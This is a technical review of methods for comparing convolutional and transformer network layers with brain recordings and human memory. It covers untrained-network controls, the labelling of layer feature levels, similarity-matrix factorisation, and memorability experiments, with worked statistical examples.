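The effect of training looks smaller for photographs of objects, faces and places. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine architectures with brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. Untrained networks matched the human inferior temporal cortex about equally well at every layer, while trained networks matched it best between half and three quarters of the way through. Yet only five of the nine architectures had any layer that matched significantly better after training, even without correcting for the number of tests.

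When Storrs and colleagues combined each network's layers, training raised the share of explainable variance that the networks explained from about 12% to 19%, a relative increase of 57%. Reweighting the trained features to fit the brain data raised the share to 48%. Training may therefore produce many of the right features without giving them the same relative importance as the brain does.

The two studies also used different controls. Kalfas and colleagues drew weights from a standard starting distribution. Storrs and colleagues replaced each layer's weights and biases with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the trained ones, so their control keeps some effects of training. For instance, if training has made a layer's average weight negative, fewer units will be active in the control too, which changes the correlations between images. This control is good for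 testing whether the arrangement of the weights matters, but a network's actual starting weights are a better baseline for the total effect of training.

Architecture alone explains much of the match between convolutional networks and the earliest visual areas. In Mehta and Bonner's comparison with macaque recordings, the untrained network matched the primary visual cortex better than any trained one. In early visual areas of the human brain, all the networks trained on ordinary or coarse labels came close to the untrained one. Mehta and Bonner cite earlier reports of the same pattern, including 2025 studies by Farahat and Vinck and by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner. In these studies, untrained convolutional networks did well in early areas but fell far behind in later ones.

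Storrs and colleagues, however, found that training improved the match to the human primary visual cortex too. Their networks, images and random weights all differed from Mehta and Bonner's, so it is unclear why the results differ. Running an untrained control is safer than assuming that training has no effect on early layers.

### Changing only the training objective

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures the total effect of training, but some of that effect comes from the task the network was trained on. Mehta and Bonner isolated the task's effect by changing only the labels and keeping the architecture, images and training settings fixed.

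The labels came from the activation patterns of an already trained network. Splitting the images at the median along the direction in which the patterns varied most gave two classes. Also splitting them along the next direction gave four, and so on up to 64. With patterns from CLIP, the first split separated natural objects from manufactured ones.

Four-class training changed the first fully connected layer. Mehta and Bonner plotted 50,000 images along the layer's two main directions of variation, both for the AlexNet that had supplied the labels and for a network trained on them. The four classes overlapped in the original AlexNet but occupied separate regions in the new network. They also reduced the 1,000-class network's patterns to their main directions of variation. The reduced patterns still matched human judgements and brain activity less well than a coarsely trained network did, so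 coarse training does more than discard detail from a 1,000-class network.

The choice of classes matters as well as their number. Networks trained on eight handmade classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, matched high-level visual cortex about as well as networks trained on the original 1,000 classes. Training on classes based on raw pixels made the match worse than no training at all. So a difference between a trained and an untrained network doesn't by itself mean that training made the network more like human vision.

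Mehta and Bonner did not compute dissimilarity scores, but a simple example shows how the training objective could change them. Suppose that at a late layer, images of the same training class correlate at 0.6 and images of different classes at 0. In a large comparison set with equal numbers from each class, every image scores about 0.70 if there are two classes, 0.925 if there are eight, and 0.999 if there are 1,000. The same photographs can therefore have very different late-layer scores in two networks because one was trained to make finer distinctions. Correlations in real networks won't be this uniform, but it makes sense to compare raw scores only between networks with the same objective.

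### A control procedure

The quantity to interpret is the difference between the trained and untrained profiles, computed as follows.

1. Obtain the untrained networks. The best controls are copies saved before the first training step, as Mehta and Bonner used. If only trained weights are available, draw new ones from the distribution that the original developers used.
2. Use several copies of each kind, with different random seeds. Untrained copies cost almost nothing, so 20 is practical. Five trained copies are much better than one, since copies of the same architecture can differ considerably in their deeper layers.
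3. Give every copy the same images, with the same preparation, comparison set, recorded layers and distance measure. Re-estimate any batch normalisation values in the same way for all copies.
4. Score the images separately in each copy, then average the scores. Averaging the activation patterns themselves would be meaningless, because a given unit in one copy has no counterpart in another.
5. Subtract the untrained average from the trained average at each layer.

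For image *i* at layer ℓ, with *S* trained and *R* untrained copies, the difference is

$$\Delta_{i\ell}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}d^{\text{trained}}_{i\ell s}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}d^{\text{untrained}}_{i\ell t}$$

Suppose a photograph's average scores at four layers are 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75 in the trained networks, and 1.00, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.47 in the untrained ones. Subtracting the untrained scores from the trained ones gives −0.05, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.28, so training has kept the photograph much more distinct in the later layers than the architecture alone would. The trained scores alone don't show this effect, because they fall overall from the first layer to the last.

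The difference has its own uncertainty. If an image's score has a standard deviation of 0.04 across trained copies and 0.02 across untrained ones, five trained and 20 untrained copies give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04^2}{5}+\frac{0.02^2}{20}}\approx 0.018$$

With a single trained copy, the standard error would be about 0.040, and the researcher could not estimate it. Storrs and colleagues had one trained copy of each architecture and note that they could not separate differences between architectures from differences between seeds. Resampling the images estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of images, so it doesn't replace extra copies.

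Choosing a best layer for each network adds further variation. In Mehta and Bonner's comparison with human judgements, results varied more across their three 1,000-class networks than across the coarsely trained ones, because the selection procedure picked a later layer for one seed. Comparing every layer with its own control avoids this.

Random layers shrink the differences between images as well as the scores themselves, so the subtraction is worth repeating with scores in standard deviations from each layer's mean. Comparisons between groups also need the untrained network as a control. In the four-layer example, the red-lit dog's lead over the other photographs shrank by two thirds without any training, so a shrinking lead in a trained network is evidence of learning only if it differs from the change in the untrained one.

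## Deciding which layers hold low-level, mid-level and high-level features

An untrained control can show that training kept a photograph distinct at a late layer, but not which features make it distinct. Many researchers infer these features from the layer's depth. They take a high score at layer 1 to mean that an image has unusual low-level features, such as colours, and a high score at layer 8 to mean that its objects or scene are unusual.

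This inference holds only if the dissimilarities at a layer come mainly from features of the level that researchers assign to it. That condition can fail even if each feature peaks at the expected depth. Suppose colour accounts for 60% of the variance in dissimilarities at layer 1 and 30% at layer 5, where no other feature accounts for more than 25%. Colour peaks early, as expected, but a photo of a dog under red light may still score high at layer 5 because of the light. Someone who called layer 5 mid-level would wrongly look for the cause in the dog's fur or shape.

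### Evidence that features become more complex with depth

Researchers usually support the premise by citing Zeiler and Fergus (2014), who projected strong activations back onto the pixels that caused them. Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, object parts and whole objects. Cichy and colleagues saw a similar progression in their eight-layer network, from striped and coloured patches in early layers to complex forms in deeper ones.

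Newer visualisations show broadly the same order. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) generates images that activate chosen units as strongly as possible, and these progress from edges and textures to objects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes about 6,600 features in three transformers, 200 per layer. Colours and lines appear in the early layers and objects in the late ones. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their features represented vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, which don't fit easily into the categories of textures or parts.

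Pictures of what activates a unit have to be interpreted by someone. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) instead measured four features in 1,500 photographs. For 250 units per layer of VGG-16, they calculated how much information a unit's activation carried about each feature within its receptive field. Information about brightness was highest in the first layer and fell steadily. Information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer and information about edge orientation at the fifth, and both then dropped below their levels in an untrained network. Information about corners also rose and then fell. This is good evidence that single units follow the expected order. However, a later layer can still carry information about brightness in the combined activity of many units, and correlations between whole activation patterns may reflect that information.

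Layers can also be labelled by comparing them with the brain. Cichy and colleagues found that later layers matched regions further forward in the brain. They also compared the layers with magnetic recordings of brain activity, taken every millisecond, and found that deeper layers matched the brain's responses later. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best match was 0.35. In an untrained network the order reversed (−0.60), so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. But 0.35 is modest, and this method only gives a layer the label of the brain region it matches. If a late brain region also represents low-level features, a layer that matches it may do so too.

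### Evidence against one level per layer

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, tested the premise in four large models. They selected images with high, medium and low values of edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity, which gave nine groups of 100. They counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it. The share was more than 48% in the early layers of every model, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

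The behavior of the later layers depended on the training objective. In the two models trained to classify images, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT, the share fell considerably, as the premise predicts. DINOv2, which learned without labels, stayed sensitive to low-level features until its last layers while also grouping images by meaning. iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel, grouped images by meaning best in its middle layers and lost much of that grouping afterwards. Depth is therefore a better guide to feature level in classifiers than in other models.

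Even in a classifier, information may not build up smoothly. Mahaut and Baroni trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to detect one class of object. In the most extreme ConvNeXt example, detecting pizza, accuracy reached 100% early, fell to 50% for several layers, and then repeatedly jumped back up. Different classes were easiest to detect at different layers.

Drawings can also test whether late layers represent only objects, since such layers should treat a photograph and a drawing of the same object alike. *From photos to sketches* found that the agreement between VGG-16's dissimilarities for photographs and for drawings dropped towards the late layers. Training on stylised images reduced the drop, which suggests that the late layers of the standard network still represent something about how a picture depicts its object.

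A feature can also be present in layers other than the one where it peaks. *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects* summarised 480 kinds of object by their positions on five dimensions. The resulting dissimilarities correlated significantly with those at every layer of AlexNet and VGG-16. The correlations peaked at the first fully connected layer but remained high in the next two.

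### Seven annotated features in an image network and a video network

The most detailed test comes from Karapetian, Lenders and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans*. They used a game engine to render 1,440 scenes, combining three characters, 20 rooms, four approximate camera positions and six actions, such as playing the guitar or picking up a bottle. Each scene exists as both a still image and a 300-millisecond video of nine frames.

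Because the engine generates the scenes, it also provides exact values for properties that are hard to measure in photographs. Karapetian and colleagues chose five candidate mid-level features and added edges as a low-level feature and the action as a high-level one. Their image network was ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network trained to classify scenes. Their video network was a version of ResNet-18 that also filters across time and was trained to classify actions. They recorded the output of all eight blocks in each network.

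They first compressed any annotations or activations that had many dimensions. Then, for each feature and block, they used regression to predict the block's activations from the feature's annotations. They fitted the regression on 1,080 scenes and tested it on 180 scenes in rooms that were not in the training set. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual activations, giving more weight to the directions in which the activations varied most.

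Every feature predicted the activations significantly at every block of both networks. The table shows the block (numbered 1 to 8) where each prediction was most accurate.

| Feature | What the annotation records | Peak in the image network | Peak in the video network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Outlines found by the Canny edge detector | Among the mid-level features | Among the mid-level features |
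| Reflectance | Colour of each surface | 1 | 1 |
| Lighting | Light at each pixel | 1 | 5 |
| World normals | Direction each surface faces | 8 | After lighting, before or alongside depth |
| Scene depth | Distance from the camera | 6 | 6 |
| Skeleton position | Horizontal and vertical coordinates of 14 body parts | 8 | 8 |
| Action identity | Which of the six actions is happening | Intermediate | Late |

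The candidate mid-level features peaked anywhere from the first block to the last, and edges didn't peak first. Karapetian and colleagues suggest that edges peaked later than expected because Canny outlines resemble silhouettes, which may depend on shape processing deeper in the network. If so, how a feature is measured can affect its apparent level. The peaks also had wide confidence intervals, and they changed when the researchers altered the input resolution or used a network trained to classify actions from still images.

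The same annotations gave a clearer order in the brain. In electrical recordings from 15 people who saw the images and 20 who saw the videos, responses to edges peaked at about 90 milliseconds, mid-level features between roughly 100 and 250, and actions at about 410. Poor annotations therefore probably don't fully explain the weak order in the networks. Across the seven features, the order of the peaks in the brain correlated with the order in the network at 0.88 for videos and 0.64 for images, but the correlation for images was not significant.

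Every feature was a significant predictor at every block, but each regression used one feature at a time, and the features overlap. Lighting resembles reflectance, surface direction resembles depth, and the positions of body parts depend on the action. A feature could therefore predict a block's activations partly because it is related to another feature that the block represents. Still, the result means that a layer's number alone is not enough to infer that a feature has no influence there.

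Skeleton position is the clearest case, because body-part coordinates predicted the activations best at the last block even though they record location in the image, which a strictly high-level layer would have discarded. The coordinates also reflect how large the character appears, since the distance from head to feet grows as the character gets closer to the camera. Some of the effect may come from the action, but position alone can persist late in a network, as Lee and colleagues found at AlexNet's layer 6.

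The macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual region, also appears to keep information about an object's position and size. According to *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, earlier work had shown that a linear decoder can recover both from activity there. Training the monkeys to recognise objects improved the decoding, by 20.5% for vertical position. A visual system can therefore learn to recognise objects without discarding their position or apparent size.

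### The same layer under different labels

Studies label the same layer differently because there is no agreed test. In AlexNet, Hovhannisyan and colleagues call layer 6 "middle", while Shang and colleagues say it represents high-level visual features. Hovhannisyan and colleagues call layer 3 "early", but *Visual perception of highly memorable images is mediated by a distributed network* uses layer 1 as its low-level measure and layer 7 as its high-level one.

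The patterns Hovhannisyan and colleagues saw in their layers fit the labels low-level, mid-level and high-level only loosely. Layer 3 grouped objects by outline, which suggests shape, usually a mid-level feature. Layer 6 separated objects with thin parts or many changes of colour from plainer ones, which seems lower-level than shape. Layer 8 kept some of this arrangement but began to group fruit with fruit and animals with animals.

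Papers disagree even more about the third pooling layer of VGG-16, which follows the seventh convolution. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues call it low-level. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* uses it as a model of mid-level vision because it best predicted activity in V4, an intermediate visual area. Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023), in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, took their low-level measure from the second pooling layer instead.

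Two related memory studies divide VGG-16 more finely. *Detailed Episodic Memory Depends on Concurrent Reactivation of Basic Visual Features* treats layers 1–4 as low-level, 5–9 as mid-level, 10–13 as high-level and 14–16 as semantic. *Feature-specific neural reactivation during episodic memory* uses layers 2, 7, 13 and 16 for the same four levels. Both schemes class the seventh convolutional layer, which Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues call low-level, as mid-level.

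These disagreements make results harder to compare. A finding that "low-level similarity" affects memory could be about colour in one study and the outline of an object in another. Reporting the layer's exact name avoids some of the confusion, but a name like "third pooling layer" doesn't identify the features that layer represents.

### How to establish what a layer represents

A better approach is to measure the features and test each layer against them.

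1. Measure candidate features directly, without using the network under test. Mahaut and Baroni measured edge density as the proportion of pixels on an edge, colour warmth by comparing the red and blue channels, and texture complexity by how much local changes in intensity vary across the image. People can label objects and scenes, and a game engine can supply depth and lighting.
2. Build a dissimilarity matrix for each feature. For colour warmth, the dissimilarity of two images can be the absolute difference between their values. For category, it can be 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.
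3. Correlate each feature's matrix with the matrix of every layer, including those where the feature isn't expected. Shuffling the image labels gives a significance test.
4. Remove what the features share, using a partial correlation or a regression that includes all of them.
5. Repeat the analysis with images that vary one feature at a time.
6. Give the layer a label only if features of one level clearly contribute more than the others. Otherwise, report the mixture.

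For two features *F* and *G* and a layer *L*, the partial correlation in step 4 is

$$r_{LF\cdot G}=\frac{r_{LF}-r_{LG}\,r_{FG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LG}^2)(1-r_{FG}^2)}}$$

where *r*<sub>LF</sub> is the correlation between the layer's matrix and that of feature *F*, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose the colour and category matrices correlate at 0.5, as they might in a set with many red fire engines and green plants.

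| | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Category | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Colour, with category removed | 0.45 | 0 |
| Category, with colour removed | 0 | 0.54 |

The raw correlations suggest that both layers represent both features. The partial correlations attribute layer 1's dissimilarities to colour and layer 5's to category.

This correction works only for features that the researcher has measured, and it becomes unreliable when those features overlap heavily. If two matrices correlate at 0.95, less than 10% of the variance in one is independent of the other. Removing a poorly measured feature also leaves some of its influence behind.

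To test whether a layer responds more to colour or to objects, a researcher could photograph 20 objects under five colours of light, giving 100 images. Across pairs of these images, sharing an object and sharing a colour are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. At each layer, the researcher compares the average dissimilarity of pairs that share only the object with that of pairs that share only the colour. If these averages are 0.5 and 0.2, changing the light alters the layer's activation pattern more than changing the object does, so colour dominates. If they are 0.1 and 0.8, the object dominates.

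Existing image sets allow several such comparisons. Singer and colleagues used photographs, detailed drawings and rough sketches of the same 48 objects, so only the depiction changes. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used two image sets that separate shape from category. In every network they tested, category had an influence independent of shape, and this influence peaked at the last fully connected layer. This gives good support to the usual high-level label for the end of the network, at least for category.

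Natural photographs can make a layer seem to hold a feature that it doesn't. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell from each layer which parts of an image belong to an object and which to the background. With early layers, the classifier did better than chance on natural images but fell to around chance on images that isolated particular shape cues, such as convexity. On the natural images, it had apparently relied on properties that merely accompany objects in photographs.

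In Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' image triplets, relative similarity to the reference image at VGG-16's third pooling layer correlated only weakly (0.13) with the same measure at its last layer. This makes it possible to study the two layers' effects separately, but it doesn't establish which features either layer represents.

Scoring an edited copy of an image can help explain the original's score. If correcting the red light in the dog photograph lowers its score at layer 5 while the comparison set stays the same, the light was contributing to the photograph's distinctness at that layer. This doesn't show whether the network uses the colour to classify the dog.

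### Separating dissimilarity within and between categories

The labelling procedure can still go wrong if it treats all pairs of images alike. Images from different categories may differ in object, colour, texture and layout all at once, whereas images from the same category show the same kind of object, so their dissimilarity must come from something else, such as pose, background or lighting.

In *On the Selective and Invariant Representation of DCNN* (2017), Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair in aerial and satellite images. They trained AlexNet on about 24,000 images in 35 categories, reaching 94.47% accuracy. For one analysis, they chose 300 images, 30 from each of ten categories such as airports, farmland and housing. They picked images that varied in background, colour, shadow, object size and other properties. They computed dissimilarity at each of the five convolutional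 layers as one minus the Pearson correlation.

Dissimilarities were mostly 0 to 0.6 within categories and 0.6 to 1.2 between them. Some categories were also more varied than others. Pictures of housing were 0 to 0.2 apart, while pictures of green farmland were 0 to 0.6 apart. A dissimilarity of 0.5 would therefore not be unusual for two pictures of farmland, but it would be exceptional for two pictures of housing.

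As with the THINGS photographs, an overall score reflects little of this, because each of the 300 images is compared with only 29 images in its own category and 270 outside it. Cutting an image's average within-category dissimilarity from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower its overall score by only about 0.02.

The separation appeared at all five layers, including the first, whose units depend on patches only 11 pixels wide. So images can cluster by category at a layer that doesn't recognise objects. Farmland is green and coastlines contain a lot of water, so colour and texture alone can separate many aerial categories. One first-layer feature map was consistently active for aeroplanes and bare land and inactive for streams, probably for a similar reason. The matrices of layers 3, 4 and 5 were also nearly alike, so it is hard to justify labelling those layers differently on this evidence.

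The exact ranges need some caution. Chen and colleagues averaged each feature map to a single number and set weak responses to zero, using a different threshold for each category. Sharing a threshold may have made the patterns for images in the same category look more alike. The analysis also used a random 80% of the whole collection, which probably included many training images. The analysis is worth repeating with a single threshold for all categories, or none, and only images the network was not trained on.

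When labelling layers, it helps to run steps 3 and 4 separately on pairs of images from the same category and pairs from different categories. If colour predicts a late layer's dissimilarities even among dogs, the result can't be due to dogs and motorcycles having different colours. Differences between breeds might still explain it, so a narrower category gives a stricter test.

### Extracting dimensions from a similarity matrix

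Steps 1 to 6 can test only the features on the researcher's list. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, work in the other direction, starting from the similarities and extracting dimensions that could have produced them. Their method approximates the similarity matrix *S* of *n* images as

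$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\geq 0$$

where *W* has one row per image and one column per dimension. Each entry is the image's weight on a dimension, and no weight can be negative. The similarity of two images is the sum, over dimensions, of the products of their weights.

For example, suppose there is an "animal" dimension and a "red" dimension. A dog under red light has weights (1, 0.8), a dog in daylight (1, 0) and a red motorcycle (0, 0.8). The two dogs have a similarity of 1, the red-lit dog and the motorcycle 0.64, and the daylight dog and the motorcycle 0. The red-lit dog resembles the other dog because both are animals and the motorcycle because both are red, but you can't tell this from its average similarity of 0.82. Because weights can't be negative, dimensions can't cancel each other out when they are added into a similarity, which tends to make the dimensions easier to name.

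In practice the researcher has only the similarities, *S*, and must find the weights, *W*. The program adjusts *W* to minimise the squared difference between *S* and *WW*<sup>⊤</sup>, skipping missing pairs. It then repeats the fit from 30 random starting points, matches the dimensions across the results, and keeps the most central solution.

To choose the number of dimensions, Mahner and colleagues hide some similarities and check how well each candidate number predicts them. Ordinary cross-validation is unreliable here because the entries in the similarity matrix constrain one another. If most of the matrix is visible, it may already determine the hidden values, and the test then favours too many dimensions. The researchers avoid this by using only a sparse selection of entries for each fit. In simulations, their procedure found the true number more accurately than two standard methods.

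The method found between 2 and 268 dimensions in each of seven data sets, which included human judgements, brain recordings and word associations. Reliability exceeded 0.82 in every data set. In CLIP, the image-and-caption model, some dimensions corresponded to colour and others to meaning, such as whether something is animate. One representation can therefore mix low-level and high-level features, and a single label would hide this.

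The method can also test hypotheses. Correlating a feature's matrix with a whole layer's matrix weakens the signal from a minor feature, because the layer's other features contribute to the same similarities. Comparing the feature with its best-matching dimension avoids this. In simulations with added noise, Mahner and colleagues detected the true features at noise levels where whole-matrix correlations often failed to. But they gave their method the correct number of dimensions, so its advantage may be smaller in real use.

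The method requires non-negative similarities, but dissimilarity scores may be based on Pearson correlations, which can be negative. For non-negative activations, Mahner and colleagues use the dot product, which, unlike Pearson correlation, depends on response magnitude. Dividing each rectified pattern by its length first would remove the effect of magnitude and give cosine similarities, which are also non-negative. But the dimensions would then explain cosine similarity and might not fully account for scores based on Pearson correlation.

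The method fits each layer's matrix separately, so the researcher has to match the dimensions afterwards to compare layers. The method also recovers dimensions less well when most images have some weight on most of them, which could be a problem in early layers if nearly every photograph contains the same kinds of edges. If the number of dimensions is too high, the extra ones may look meaningful but reflect only noise. A dimension whose top images all look red is therefore a good candidate for step 1, where the researcher can measure redness directly and test it on new images.

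## Using layer scores to explain human memory and similarity judgements

A layer's scores can predict which images people remember or find alike, even when nobody knows exactly which features the layer represents. Some earlier studies had found that people remember distinctive images better, while others had linked good memory to similarity. In two experiments published in *Learning & Memory*, Koch and colleagues tested whether the relationship between distinctiveness and memory depends on the layer.

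### Choosing photographs by layer

Koch and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to AlexNet's layers 1, 3, 5 and 8, with 25 people per layer. Each participant saw the 50 most similar scenes at their assigned layer and the 50 most "discriminable", the researchers' term for scenes with high dissimilarity scores, in random order. Each photograph appeared for four seconds while the participant judged whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

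The participants did not know a memory test would follow. They played Tetris for five minutes, typed descriptions of all the scenes they could recall, and then took a recognition test. This test mixed the 100 studied photographs with 100 new ones from the same scene categories, so someone who had studied an igloo would also see a new igloo. A hit is an "old" response to a studied photograph, and a false alarm is an "old" response to a new one.

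The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of an "old" response divided by the probability of a "new" one. A hit rate of 75% means odds of 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.30 raises the hit rate to about 80%, and multiplying them by 2.04 raises it to about 86%.

At layer 1, the odds of a hit were 1.30 times higher for discriminable photographs than for similar ones. At layer 8, they were 1.26 times higher for similar photographs. Layers 3 and 5 showed no difference in hits. The effect of similarity changed significantly from layer 1 to layer 8, which is better evidence of a difference between layers than separate tests at each layer. With all four layers pooled, similarity had no effect.

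The second experiment tested 50 new people, 25 at layer 1 and 25 at layer 8, and left out the recall task. Both effects were in the same direction as before and larger, with odds ratios of 2.04 for layer 1 and 1.62 for layer 8. For each comparison, the table shows which set drew more "old" responses and the odds ratio.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, hits | Discriminable, 1.30 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Similar, 1.26 |
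| Experiment 1, false alarms | Similar, 1.39 | No clear difference | Discriminable, 1.6 | Discriminable, 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, hits | Discriminable, 2.04 | Not tested | Not tested | Similar, 1.62 |
| Experiment 2, false alarms | No clear difference | Not tested | Not tested | Discriminable, 2.1 |

People can score more hits simply by saying "old" more often, so the false alarms matter too. If scenes that are similar at layer 8 merely felt familiar, people should have made more false alarms on new scenes of that kind. They made fewer, so they seemed to tell old from new better.

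The finding of no effect at layer 5 applies only to hits, not to false alarms. Adding the differences in hits and false alarms on the log-odds scale gives a rough measure of how well people separated old photographs from new ones. In the first experiment, discriminable scenes had an advantage of 0.26 + 0.33 = 0.59 at layer 1, and similar scenes had an advantage of 0.23 + 0.66 = 0.89 at layer 8. They also had an advantage of about 0.5 at layer 5, almost all of it from false alarms.

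Koch and colleagues point out that the new photographs were less well controlled than the studied ones. They gave each new photograph the label of the studied photograph from its category, so a new kitchen counted as similar if the studied kitchen was similar. Two kitchens can have quite different scores, so an analysis based on each new photograph's own score would be more convincing.

### New people, the same photographs

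The second experiment shows that the result holds for other people. It provides much less evidence about other photographs, because the selection rule is deterministic and should pick the same images from the same 1,000 scenes. If the 50 most similar scenes at layer 8 happened to include several striking ones, both experiments would show an advantage for similar scenes.

The statistical models have the same limitation. They include a random effect for participants, which allows for differences in memory between people, but none for photographs. The confidence intervals therefore reflect uncertainty about people but not about how the results would vary with other photographs.

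A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the first experiment, the standard error of each difference in log-odds was about 0.095. Suppose that photographs also vary in how well people remember them, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds. Around an average hit rate of 75%, this would put about two thirds of the photographs between 62% and 85%. With 50 photographs in each set, the standard error becomes

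$$\sqrt{0.095^2+\frac{2\times 0.6^2}{50}}\approx 0.153$$

The differences of 0.26 at layer 1 and 0.23 at layer 8 would then be 1.7 and 1.5 standard errors from zero, so neither would be significant. The second experiment's differences of 0.71 and 0.48 would still be significant, at 4.7 and 3.2 standard errors. Chance variation among the photographs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the first experiment alone would be weak evidence.

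It is unclear why the effects grew. At layer 1, the increase from 0.26 to 0.71 is more than three standard errors, so differences between the two groups of participants probably don't explain it. Typing descriptions may have strengthened memory for some scenes that people would otherwise have missed. If so, the size of the effect depends on what people do between studying the images and taking the test.

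### How far the layers overlap

At the extremes, layer 1 ranks photographs in nearly the opposite order to the later layers, so its sets and theirs have many photographs in common, but with opposite labels. The table shows how many photographs from each set of 50 are also among layer 1's extremes; chance would give about 2.5.

| Set of 50 | Also similar at layer 1 | Also discriminable at layer 1 |
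|---|---|---|
| Similar at layer 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Discriminable at layer 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Similar at layer 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Discriminable at layer 5 | 21 | 0 |
| Similar at layer 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Discriminable at layer 8 | 17 | 0 |

Scenes that are similar at layer 8 therefore tend to be distinct at layer 1. If being distinct at layer 1 makes a scene easier to remember, people will tend to remember the scenes that are similar at layer 8 better, even if layer 8 has no influence on memory.

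The overlap gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. The estimate assumes that only layer 1 matters, that its discriminable scenes are 0.13 above average in log-odds and its similar scenes 0.13 below, and that all other scenes are average. The similar set at layer 8 would then gain 6/50 × 0.13 and the discriminable set would lose 17/50 × 0.13. The resulting difference of 0.06 is about a quarter of the observed 0.23. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a difference of 0.16, about a third of the observed 0.48.

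These estimates are probably too low, because scenes that fell just short of the layer 1 cutoff count as average here, although they are likely to differ from the average in the same direction as scenes that met it. The confounding also works in reverse, since an effect of layer 8 would produce part of the apparent effect at layer 1.

Layer 5 offers a weak test of whether layer 1 explains everything. Its sets overlap with layer 1's even more than layer 8's do, so if layer 1 is the full explanation, layer 5 should show a larger advantage for similar scenes. The predicted difference in hits is about 0.09, and the observed difference was almost zero. But 0.09 is about one standard error, so the result can't rule out the explanation.

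Koch and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each layer. Each standard deviation increase in discriminability at layer 1 multiplied the odds of a hit by 1.14 in the first experiment and 1.41 in the second. Each standard deviation increase in similarity at layer 8 multiplied them by 1.12 and 1.27. These estimates are confounded in the same way as the comparisons between sets. Every scene has a score at all four layers, so a single regression could include them all and estimate each layer's effect with the others held constant.

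### Does choosing images in advance establish causes?

Koch and colleagues call their design prospective assignment and compare it to a clinical trial. They argue that it gives stronger evidence of causation than the usual approach of collecting memory data first and looking for predictors afterwards.

The researchers fixed the scores and the sets before seeing any memory data, so they couldn't choose a measure because it fitted those data. Random assignment made the four groups of people comparable.

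However, the experiments mainly compare similar and discriminable photographs that the same people saw, and the photographs weren't assigned to those labels at random. A photograph is discriminable at layer 1 because of what it looks like, and it may also have more contrast, more people in it or a more unusual subject. Choosing it in advance doesn't remove those differences. The experiments are good evidence that the scores predict memory for these scenes, but they don't show that changing a scene's score would change how well people remember it.

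A stronger causal test would change the score while keeping the photograph the same. Half the participants could study a photograph of a dog under red light among other red-lit scenes, and the other half could study it among daylight scenes. Simpson and colleagues came close to this with their study lists, and images with more look-alikes at late layers tended to lose their memory advantage. That suggests high-level similarity harms memory, which is the opposite of the layer 8 result.

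### Distinct scenes and better memory at every layer

An analysis of a larger set of scenes also conflicts with the layer 8 result. *From seeing to remembering* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 2,221 scenes from an earlier experiment in which people reported when a photograph was a repeat. Each scene's memory score was its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate.

They passed the scenes through a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise both objects and places, and recorded activations from its five pooling layers and first two fully connected layers. At each layer, they measured distinctness as the Euclidean distance from a scene to its nearest neighbour among about 10,000 photographs. More distinct scenes had better memory scores at all seven layers, and the relationship was strongest at the last three.

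Lin and colleagues then tested 45 people on scenes from the top and bottom 30% for distinctness at the last pooling layer. Participants saw six scenes for 34 to 167 milliseconds each, then said whether a test scene had been among them. Distinctness again had a large effect on hit rates.

These results agree with Koch and colleagues' result for layer 1. The two studies' results conflict for late layers, where one found that similarity helps memory and the other found that distinctness does.

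### Response magnitude as a possible explanation

In Lin and colleagues' study, the distance to a scene's nearest neighbour at the last pooling layer correlated at 0.99 with response magnitude, so it measured almost the same thing as how strongly the network responded to the scene. Correlation-based scores ignore response magnitude.

Earlier work had already linked response magnitude to memory. In *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019) recorded from two monkeys as they judged whether photographs were new or familiar. They combined recordings from 27 sessions to get the responses of 707 units in the inferotemporal cortex to 107 images. The length of the combined response vector correlated at 0.68 with how memorable a network predicted each image would be for people. These predictions also tracked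 which images the monkeys remembered.

Jaegle and colleagues found the same relationship in three convolutional networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, none of which had any training in memory. The relationship generally grew stronger with depth, and in the network they examined in most detail, it was stronger at every layer than in a copy with random weights. Training a network to recognise things therefore seems to be enough to make it respond more strongly to memorable images. *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders* (2025) reports a similar link in transformers between higher activations and better memory.

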